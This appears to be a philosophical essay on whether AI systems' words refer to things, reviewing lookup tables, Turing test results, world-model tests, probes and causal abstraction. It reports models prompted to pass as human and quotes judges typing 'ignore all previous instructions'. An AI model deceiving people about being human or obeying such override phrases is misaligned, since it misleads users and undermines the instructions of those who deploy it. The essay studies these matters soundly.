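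If the two sides had no such object in common, they could use a physical process. Physicists long assumed that the mirror image of any process was also a possible process. In 1957, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues announced an experiment showing that this is false for a kind of radioactive decay. We could describe cobalt-60 to our correspondents by counting, as the atom with 27 protons and 33 neutrons in its nucleus. They would cool some of it almost to absolute zero inside a coil of wire carrying a current, so that the nuclei lined up, and find that more electrons flew out towards one end of the coil than the other. If they then turned that end to point upwards and stood facing the coil, the electrons in the nearest part of the wire would be moving from left to right. (For correspondents made of antimatter, the result would be the other way round.)

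They get most of their information from the text, which specifies what to build and where to look. The observation adds only the answer to one yes-or-no question, but they couldn't have got that answer from the text.

Patel and Pavlick's grids pose a small version of the same problem. When they swapped "left" and "right", GPT-3 did almost exactly as well as before, so it could evidently work out which side was which from the examples in the prompt. With compass directions, we can count how many examples a learner would need. Suppose that all it has learned from text is which directions are opposite and which are adjacent. It could then fit the eight names onto a compass in 16 ways, since the names can be rotated to any of eight positions and also flipped. If somebody shows it north, two ways remain, which differ only in which side is east. Showing it east as well would leave one, but showing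 it south would not help, because it could already work out where south was.

"Coconut" should be easier than "left" in one respect, because coconuts have no mirror image that would fit everything people write about them equally well. The octopus is also less cut off than the story suggests. When A and B say good night, the cable goes quiet for hours, and the octopus may notice that the water is dark. It has felt cold, counted things and watched objects float. If it connected a few dozen English words with experiences like these, it could learn from the messages that a coconut is round and hairy, is about the size of a person's head, and floats. It might then recognise a coconut drifting over the cable, even though nobody had shown it one before.

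## What behavioural tests of AI systems show about understanding

Bender and Koller's octopus had to guess how B would reply. A machine wouldn't have to guess if somebody had already written down a good reply to every message it could receive. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine to show that even perfect conversation is not enough for intelligence.

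### A table of every conversation

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on.

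The machine would pass any test that lasted an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so even brilliant games are no evidence that the man is brilliant.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also an extreme case of Davidson's worry that a judge might find meaning in replies only because a programmer put it there. Someone who thinks words inherit their reference could still say that the machine's "apple" refers to apples, as the word does in a book.

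Watching the machine act would not rule out a lookup table either. Block argues that senses could deliver only a finite number of different patterns in a given time, so programmers could in principle list what a robot should do after every possible sequence of patterns.

An obvious objection is that the table would be too big. If we allow 26 letters and a space, the number of texts of 1,000 characters is

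27^1000 ≈ 10^1431,

whereas the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help enough. Block considers an estimate that allows only 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, which still gives 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences. A robot's table would be worse. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3010, and the robot would see many pictures in an hour.

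Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply seems right. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or adding general-purpose tricks, but he accepted that these would only postpone the problem.

Testers, however, deal with machines that can be built. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few to store Block's lookup table. If it replies sensibly to almost anything, it must work out its replies by a method that is far more compact than a list and that uses regularities in what people write. Good conversation from a real machine is therefore better evidence of understanding than the same conversation from Block's machine.

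Those regularities might only concern which words go together, and have nothing to do with apples. A compact method doesn't guarantee understanding either. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and swapping pronouns. If somebody complains that it doesn't agree with them, it can turn the complaint into a question about why they think so. Block says about 200 lines of code are enough for this. ELIZA can answer any message, so it covers more conversations than any table could, but it plainly understands none of them.

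Block also imagines a computer that predicts what someone would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. He thinks it would be doing physics and not holding a conversation. This example is less convincing than the table, because the calculation would have to reproduce everything that happened in the person's brain.

### A machine that people took for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested ELIZA and three language models in a version of Turing's game. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which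 was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Every language model received a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that it was human, and some background about the game and recent news. In other games, two of the models also had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and video games. This character used slang, never ended a sentence with a full stop, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

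| | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, in character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guessed would take the machine for the person half the time. In both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 in character significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that judges weren't guessing throughout. Even with the short prompt, judges were right in only 64 per cent of GPT-4.5's games, which meets the standard in Turing's forecast that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen report that judges in earlier three-party tests spotted older models more than 90 per cent of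 the time.

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27 per cent), such as a typing mistake, or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Judges who said something strange, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were more often right, but few tried either. Some judges who chose ELIZA as the human thought an AI would not be so rude.

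The results are good evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short conversation, but weak evidence about what its words referred to. Its success rate doubled when it was given a character to play, although its weights were the same. A change of style, such as dropping full stops, is very unlikely to make a model's "apple" start referring to apples. GPT-4o also did slightly worse than ELIZA, which only rearranges what people type. And the people who played against GPT-4.5 in character lost 73 per cent of their games, which is no reason to think their words failed to refer. By the reasoning in the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, a pass should hardly change the judge's mind if systems pass or fail for reasons unrelated to reference.

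Jones and Bergen answer a similar worry about intelligence by arguing that a model can fail the Turing test for superficial reasons but can't pass it with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. This is reasonable, and GPT-4.5 certainly did more than leave out full stops. But a machine could seem human in a chat about hobbies without ever having to show what any of its words refer to in the world. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence.

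A better test would make a superficial method fail. Alberts (2022), in *Is it possible not to cheat on the Turing Test?*, calls it cheating when a system takes shortcuts that produce the right output for a narrow purpose but limit what else it can do. If shortcuts do limit a system in this way, a tester might expose one by changing the task while keeping the subject the same.

### Directions through Manhattan

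Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tried this with taxi directions. They took the starts and destinations of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained language models only on these routes. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

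The models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were drivable, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest. Nearly all their individual turns were legal too. But Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves can be very poor evidence that a model tracks its location. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without using any information about the position.

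They therefore tested whether the models treated two routes as equivalent when they had reached the same corner and had the same destination. A model should allow exactly the same directions from there after either route. They call this test compression. The opposite test, distinction, checks whether a model correctly allows different directions after routes that have reached different corners or have different destinations. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

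| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(Precision is how many of the differences that a model implies are real, and recall is how many of the real differences it captures.)

Vafa and colleagues also drew the city implied by each model's directions. For the model trained on random routes, the drawing included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes by a model with a good map might have caused this, they added mistakes to correct directions at the same rate as the model's. The drawing from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan.

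The faults mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. They replaced some of a model's turns with other legal ones and checked whether it still produced a drivable route. Replacing 1 per cent of turns at random cut the success rate of the model trained on the shortest routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced.

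This is much more relevant to reference than whether a model can pass for a person. Suppose we interpret some state of the first model as standing for the corner of Broadway and 42nd Street. If the model gives different directions from there depending on the route it took, we would need so many exceptions that the interpretation would hardly help us predict anything. But the evidence is mixed, because the model trained on random routes nearly always told different places apart and handled detours well, even though it often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

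People's mental maps aren't perfect either. Someone may know two routes to the station by heart without realising that they pass the same church on different sides, and we wouldn't say that this person's word "church" referred to nothing. Vafa and colleagues compared the models with the true map, which is a good way to find faults but doesn't show how many a taxi driver's mental map would have.

Larger models trained on ordinary text had similar faults. In one puzzle, three people take three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which statements could come next, and its compression score was only 0.21. Testing it only on puzzles with a fully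 settled arrangement would not have revealed this.

### Planets without gravity

A model may also predict what will happen without learning why. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

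Researchers trained a model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learnt to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on a planet. If it had already found Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical one, which differed for each sample of solar systems.

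Underneath this test is a general method for finding out which things a model treats as the same. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled games, and see what labels it gives to others. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

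- how often the model gives matching labels to two games that have reached the same position;
- how often it gives different labels to two games that have reached different positions.

Both measures are necessary, because a model that labelled every game 1 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The Othello models grouped games mainly by which moves were legal next, not by where the pieces were. Two different positions can allow the same moves, so these models made the same sort of mistake that a robot makes in a table-top test when its word "apple" stands for red things.

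Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with gravity depended a good deal on how the researchers had set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which began as a list of random numbers, so the codes for neighbouring intervals were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly recovered the intervals' order, and the network represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud. Because it couldn't measure distances, the network had little chance of finding the law of gravity, which depends on them.

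Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, a network that could look far back along the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler had. When it could look only at the immediate past, it began to represent forces, as Newton had. They determined this by examining its internal states as well as its predictions, which raises questions of its own. The 2025 study therefore can't show that such networks are incapable of finding the law. But accurate predictions of orbits are still poor evidence that a network has found it, because a network that had only fitted ellipses would make them too.

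Kepler didn't know Newton's law, but his word "Mars" still referred to Mars. So a model's failure to find a law of force is evidence about its knowledge of physics, but much weaker evidence about whether any of its symbols stand for planets. The taxi test is closer to a test of reference because it checks whether a model keeps track of one and the same place.

### Stating a concept and using it

People usually assume that someone who can define a word correctly can also use it correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption depends on how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so one question can reveal the mistake. Exams can be short because people get a concept wrong in only a few ways.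 If a machine can get it wrong in other ways, the same exam may not work. When a system correctly answers the questions that would prove a person's understanding but lacks the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task using the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

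Overall, the models failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. They misjudged whether an example was genuine about 27.5 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1. Results varied a good deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23 per cent of the time, and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

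Armstrong's measure of grounding helps to show how serious an error rate of 27.5 per cent is. Suppose half the examples are genuine and the model is equally likely to be wrong about either kind. Somebody who can't see an example lacks one bit of information about whether it is genuine. After hearing the model's verdict, that person still lacks

−(0.725 × log₂ 0.725 + 0.275 × log₂ 0.275) ≈ 0.85 bits.

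The model's verdict on the example therefore supplies only about 0.15 bits of information, although it is right nearly three times in four. A correct definition from the same model would be much more useful, so it may be better to ask for the definition and judge the example oneself.

The models' words may have referred to slant rhymes despite the mistakes. Putnam could say a few true things about elms without being able to pick one out, and his word "elm" still referred to elms. But Putnam knew he couldn't recognise an elm, whereas these models answered without warning that they couldn't recognise slant rhymes. A tester who wants to act on what a system says has more reason to worry about the missing warning than about the mistakes.

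Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't one, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. If we halve their scores again, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini about 1.5 per cent. In another test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and marked its own answers. o3-mini disagreed with itself 33 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 23 per cent. The two tests put these models in opposite orders, so they probably don't both measure how well a model understands things in general.

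Part of the second test also required a model to write a slightly wrong answer on purpose. If it accidentally wrote a right answer and later marked it right, it would lose a point. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model must have made a mistake somewhere whenever its mark doesn't match the kind of answer it was asked to write. But a model that fails to write a wrong answer might still understand cousins or rhymes perfectly well.

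The study's most serious weakness is that it didn't give the tasks to people. It claims that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and its examples make this plausible. Still, plenty of students can define strict dominance in game theory but fail to construct a game that has it. Without a human comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 40 per cent is peculiar to machines. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The method will remain useful, since anyone can ask a new model to define a concept and then use it.

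### Reading instructions as text

In 2020, Armstrong gave GPT-3 a list of instructions for whoever continued the text. They included saying whether the writer was a human or a machine, avoiding lists, spelling out numbers, and writing every third sentence in another language. The list ended in the middle of a new item, "The problems began when I started to". GPT-3 continued with a list of facts about a children's novel, with dates in figures. Armstrong concluded that it had treated the instructions as text to continue rather than instructions to follow. He thought most people would have understood them easily.

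A reader objected that the right answer was unclear. The instructions contradicted one another, and because the text stopped partway through the list, nothing suggested it was time to follow them. The reader also recalled a classroom exercise in which the last instruction on a sheet is to ignore the others and write one's name, which most people fail because they don't read to the end. This is a strong objection to Armstrong's conclusion. A test that people also fail can't separate those who understand the words from those who don't, and Armstrong had not tried the test on people.

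In a later test, Armstrong used a newer version of GPT-3 and a simpler text about a woman who goes to work every day and dies on a Friday. When every line repeated that she had died, the model put the probability of her going to work on the Saturday at more than 99.7 per cent. When the text mentioned her death only once, that probability fell to about 43 per cent, and the probability of somebody finding her dead was about 34 per cent. The same model looked hopeless or fairly sensible depending on how strongly the text set up a pattern. Armstrong thought it had a little understanding of the words. Another reader suggested changing the day of her death as a control, to see whether the answers changed too.

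Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, so a current system should be far more likely than the original GPT-3 to follow Armstrong's list. But as with GPT-4.5's slang, success would be weak evidence that the system's words had become better connected with the world, because training may have changed how it responds to a text without changing what the words in the text refer to.

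Armstrong also described a better-designed test. Suppose a model continues somebody's diary, which often mentions the weather. The model may be using only patterns in the diary, or it may be working out tomorrow's weather and then what the diarist would write about it. One day, the diarist writes that if tomorrow is sunny, she will go on holiday for two days and leave the diary at home. If the model is following the weather and expects sun, it should leave the next page blank, whereas a model that only continued the usual pattern would presumably write another entry. The test works only if the model hasn't read diaries in which a blank page follows such an entry, because it could have learnt that pattern too.

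### What makes a test informative

So a tester needs situations that the system has not met in training. These are hard to find, because developers rarely publish everything that a model has read, and questions that work well soon appear on the web. To get around this, the ARC-AGI-3 test puts AI systems into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Even then, a score may depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the test, just as GPT-4.5's success with judges depended on its prompt. A tester should therefore describe the whole system she tested, not only the model. A high score also would not show what the system's words refer to, because the system could find its way around a new environment without using words for anything in it.

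The tester should also change the world during the test. The taxi models looked faultless until they were forced off their routes. For apples, she could set out 50 numbered boxes and toss a coin for each to decide whether to put an apple in it. This gives 2^50 possible arrangements, or about 10^15, too many for any practical version of Block's table to contain an answer for each. If the robot looks into the boxes and then says correctly which ones contain apples, something inside it must vary with where the apples are. To catch a robot that had only learnt to recite its first answer, she could then move six apples while it watched and ask again in a different order.

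She should check what the system says against what it does. GPT-4o explained rhyme correctly, and the problem appeared only when it tried to finish a poem. She could ask the robot to bring her the apples from three of the boxes, and see whether it went to boxes it had said were full. If it named the right boxes but brought lemons from a bowl by the door, she would have learnt something about its word "apple" that she could not have learnt from any number of correct lists.

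Finally, the tester needs to give people the same test. Every game in Jones and Bergen's study included a real person, so they could say that GPT-4.5 did better than chance at seeming human. Neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Armstrong tested people for comparison. The people should also know the subject in roughly the way the machine does. If a system has learnt about quinces only from text, it would be unfair to compare it with a fruit grower. The tester should find people who have read about quinces but never seen one, and see how many can pick out a quince from among pears and yellow apples.

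## Whether looking inside the machine settles what its words mean

A tester who suspects that a robot has only learnt to recite its answers can move the apples and ask again. If its developers cooperate, she can also look at what happens inside it while it answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that large language models are in some ways easier to interpret than people. Researchers can read every number inside a model, alter any of them to see what changes, and start each trial from exactly the same state. Lewis imagined having complete physical knowledge of Karl, and developers can come close to having such knowledge of a neural network. The tester might hope to find a part of the network that stands for apples, so that she no longer has to work out the word's meaning from behaviour.

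### The Othello network

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and each of its layers calculates new lists from earlier ones. A probe is a small, separate model used to predict one feature of the input from these activations, such as whether a picture contains an apple. Researchers leave the network unchanged while they train the probe on cases where they already know the answer and then test it on others.

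The best-known example is a network that learnt the game of Othello. Two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and turn over any of the other player's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves using only lists of earlier moves, written like "A4". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

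*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers used a probe to detect from the network's activations whether there was, for example, a black disc on square e4. This showed only that the activations varied with the disc, so researchers also tried an intervention, changing the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changed to match. When they replaced the pattern for a black disc on e4 with the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white disc there.

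This is good evidence that the network used information about the board. It is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello networks group games mainly by which moves are legal next, because a network could encode the whole board in its activations and still rely mostly on part of it when learning a new task.

The researchers still had to decide what to look for. If they had trained the probe only on positions where Black was about to move, the pattern it found might have stood for black discs or for the discs of whoever moved next, and the probe would have been equally accurate either way. They could tell which by testing it on positions where White was about to move, just as a green apple can show whether someone uses a word to mean apples or red things.

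*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) makes a similar claim about language models and the real world. Cities and dates are closer to the tester's concerns than squares on a board. But to train a probe to read a city's location from the network, researchers must already know the location from another source, such as an atlas. Chalmers sees this as a general limitation of probes, since researchers can easily find out the truth about a board game but not about most of what people discuss.

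### How much the probe does by itself

A probe can also be so powerful that it does the recognising itself. Suppose a tester takes the raw image from a robot's camera, before the network has processed it, and gives it to a probe that is excellent at recognising apples. The probe will report apples correctly, but this doesn't show that the camera has a concept of an apple. If she used such a powerful probe on activations from deep inside the network, she could mistake the probe's ability for the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training can learn any task from it.

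Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this. In one experiment, they trained probes to predict from the activations of the language model ELMo which of 45 grammatical categories each word belonged to. For the control task, they randomly gave each word one of the 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "apple" might have been labelled a preposition every time. Because these labels were unrelated to grammar, a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and storing its label, much like Block's lookup table. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

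| Probe | Real categories | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds up weighted activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Flexible (a small neural network) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Flexible, but much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger flexible probe was very slightly better than the linear one at predicting grammar, but it was nearly as good at predicting nonsense labels, so its score of 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best, since probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second.

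A control task catches only the kind of shortcut it was designed to catch. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same random label every time, though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the task doesn't look much like real language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends control tasks as a baseline, and some researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect.

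For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The main probes evidently detected something about the states besides their position, but it concerned whether a calculation would work, not what any word referred to.

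### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers have developed interventions into a general test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, based on a theory called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test can be too permissive in much the same way as a clever probe. Interventions had seemed to avoid that problem, because a pattern that the probe had merely invented presumably wouldn't help anyone control the network.

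In one of their examples, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and a language model has to supply the name "Juana". A simple algorithm would first work out whether the giver is the friend named first or the friend named second, then choose the other one. To test whether a network does this, researchers take these steps:

1. They choose a mapping that treats part of the network's activations as the variable "which friend gives".
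2. They run the network on one sentence, but replace that part with the corresponding part from a run on another sentence.
3. They check whether the network now produces the name that the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

They train the mapping to make the third step succeed as often as possible. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, a perfect one always exists, given five assumptions:

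- Somebody could in principle list all the possible inputs one after another, as with text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms with the same outputs as the network, but those are the ones researchers wanted the test to tell apart. Roughly, the theorem holds because every layer still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough mapping can extract whatever the algorithm would have calculated and then find activations that give the required output.

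In practice, the mappings succeeded even when the last assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues tried the mango task on several sizes of a language model called Pythia and found perfect mappings for versions with random weights, which had learnt nothing.

Researchers can reassign a network's activations to the steps of a different algorithm without changing any of the network's answers, much as the permutation theorem lets us reassign the referents of every word without changing the truth value of any sentence. Both results depend on allowing any mapping, so both are much weaker if we have a good reason to rule most mappings out.

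*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result with older arguments by Putnam and Searle, who each attacked definitions of computation so loose that it was trivial to say a physical system was running a program. Many people assumed that requiring the right causes and effects would solve this problem. The new theorem suggests that we must also restrict the mapping.

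Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which in these experiments could rotate or reflect the list of activations but not distort it. The theorem no longer applies under this restriction. On the mango task, linear mappings came close to perfect only for a fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Linear mappings also sometimes did better than the network itself, so they may have partly learnt the task too.

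Another approach is to count a mapping's complexity against it, as Armstrong did with the key to his encyclopaedia. For the largest Pythia model tested, a mapping with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even the very beginning, while mappings with one or two layers worked perfectly only later. So training seemed to make the network easier to interpret in terms of the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

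Testing a mapping on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names.

### From patterns to beliefs

Suppose a probe passes all these checks, and the tester finds one pattern in a robot's network for apples and another for the north shed. If both are active, the robot may believe that there are apples in the shed, or it may have the goal of putting some there. Chalmers therefore wants interpreters to look for propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system to keep a running record of a machine's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He uses these terms broadly enough that even a thermostat can have a goal, so that the project doesn't depend on agreement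 about whether machines have minds.

Chalmers describes this as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had to rely on behaviour, and Lewis's could use all the physical facts. Chalmers's would start from the network's structure, weights, activations and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

According to Chalmers, most theories explain what mental states are about by appealing to information, use or both, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's does. Probes mainly provide evidence about the information a state carries, and interventions about how the system uses it. A pattern that appears when apples are present and makes the robot fetch apples does well on both information and use.

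Real cases are less clear. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks much like a change of belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The editing method also treated "cheese" and "fromage" separately, which suggests that the edits changed something tied to particular words rather than to what they stand for.

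In another study, researchers trained a second network to rewrite the activations of the model Claude 3 Sonnet as a list of 34 million numbers, only about 100 of which were active at once. One of these numbers responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, though other bridges could activate it too. When researchers amplified this number, Claude talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. The numbers also had to be interpreted, and the researchers used Claude itself to do this, which Chalmers considers somewhat questionable.

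Herrmann and Levinstein concentrate on belief. They ask whether a language model has some internal way of marking sentences as true or false, and propose four standards, all of which are matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the marks are logically consistent and don't change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
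- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks when it produces text.

One example shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, and these were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

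Coherence would expose that mistake but not all others. For example, a model might mark what most people in the West believe, which could be nearly as coherent as the truth. The pattern for truth also seems to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

The standard of accuracy resembles the principle of charity. Lewis allowed Karl any mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to ask for truth, mainly because it's easier to test. They leave aside questions of reference, which their standards couldn't settle, because a permuted interpretation would make the same sentences true as the ordinary one.

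### Why Davidson thought a program was not enough

In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson argued that knowing a device's program would not tell us what it was thinking. Like Searle, he held that a program specifies only how to handle symbols by their form. Even if the designer intends a symbol to represent apples, it may not represent apples for the device. Davidson concluded only that we couldn't find a semantics in the program, which leaves open whether the device has one. He thought that somebody who copied a person molecule by molecule might know all about the copy's physics and biology and still have no idea what it was thinking.

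The Othello network illustrates this. People on another planet might never have heard of Othello but play the same game with apples and pears in a tray of 64 compartments, which they name as we name the squares. Their lists of moves would look just like ours so, as in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English*, a network trained on them could end up with the same weights as the Othello network. The same probe would then work on both. We might say that a pattern stood for an apple in their network and for a black disc in ours, but no examination of the two networks would reveal the difference.

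It isn't even clear that the original network's patterns stood for physical discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a version of the network trained on random legal moves, which could have been generated without anyone putting a disc on a board.

Chalmers accepts that internal facts may not be enough. If Putnam was right about "water" on Twin Earth, an interpreter also needs to know about the machine's surroundings. She could instead describe only what Chalmers calls narrow content, which depends only on the machine's internal state. She might report that "water" meant something like "the clear liquid around here", which is often all she needs. But that description fits both H2O and XYZ, so she would still need to know where "here" was to say what the word referred to.

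Davidson also thought that we identify beliefs partly by how they ought to fit together. If we are certain that someone believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we will probably reject a translation on which she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu. We also rely on such norms when we look for beliefs inside the machine. When Herrmann and Levinstein refuse to count an incoherent pattern as a belief, they are using one of the interpreter's norms, which they couldn't have discovered by examining activations.

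### What the tester gains

Davidson's argument is about someone who knows only the program. A tester who knows what is going on inside the robot can also watch how it behaves around apples, and she learns more from both than from either alone.

Suppose she goes back to the robot with 50 numbered boxes, and a simple probe finds a pattern for "there is an apple in box 7". She switches the pattern from full to empty but leaves the real apple in the box. The robot now omits box 7 from its list, counts one apple fewer and goes to a different box when someone asks it for an apple. This is strong evidence that all these responses depend on one internal variable. If the robot had memorised a separate answer to each question, changing one answer would presumably have left the others unchanged. So she has better reason to expect sensible answers to questions she hasn't tried.

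She has not yet shown that the variable has anything to do with apples, because she changed it without changing the fruit. To test this, she could leave the network alone and replace the apple in box 7 with a pear, then a red ball, then a wax apple, letting the robot handle each one. If the pattern switches off for all three and comes back with a real apple, it responds to something much closer to apples than to their colour or shape. With a model that has only read about apples, there is no fruit for her to swap. She would have to trace the model's connection to apples through the people who wrote its training text, and she can't find them by examining its activations.
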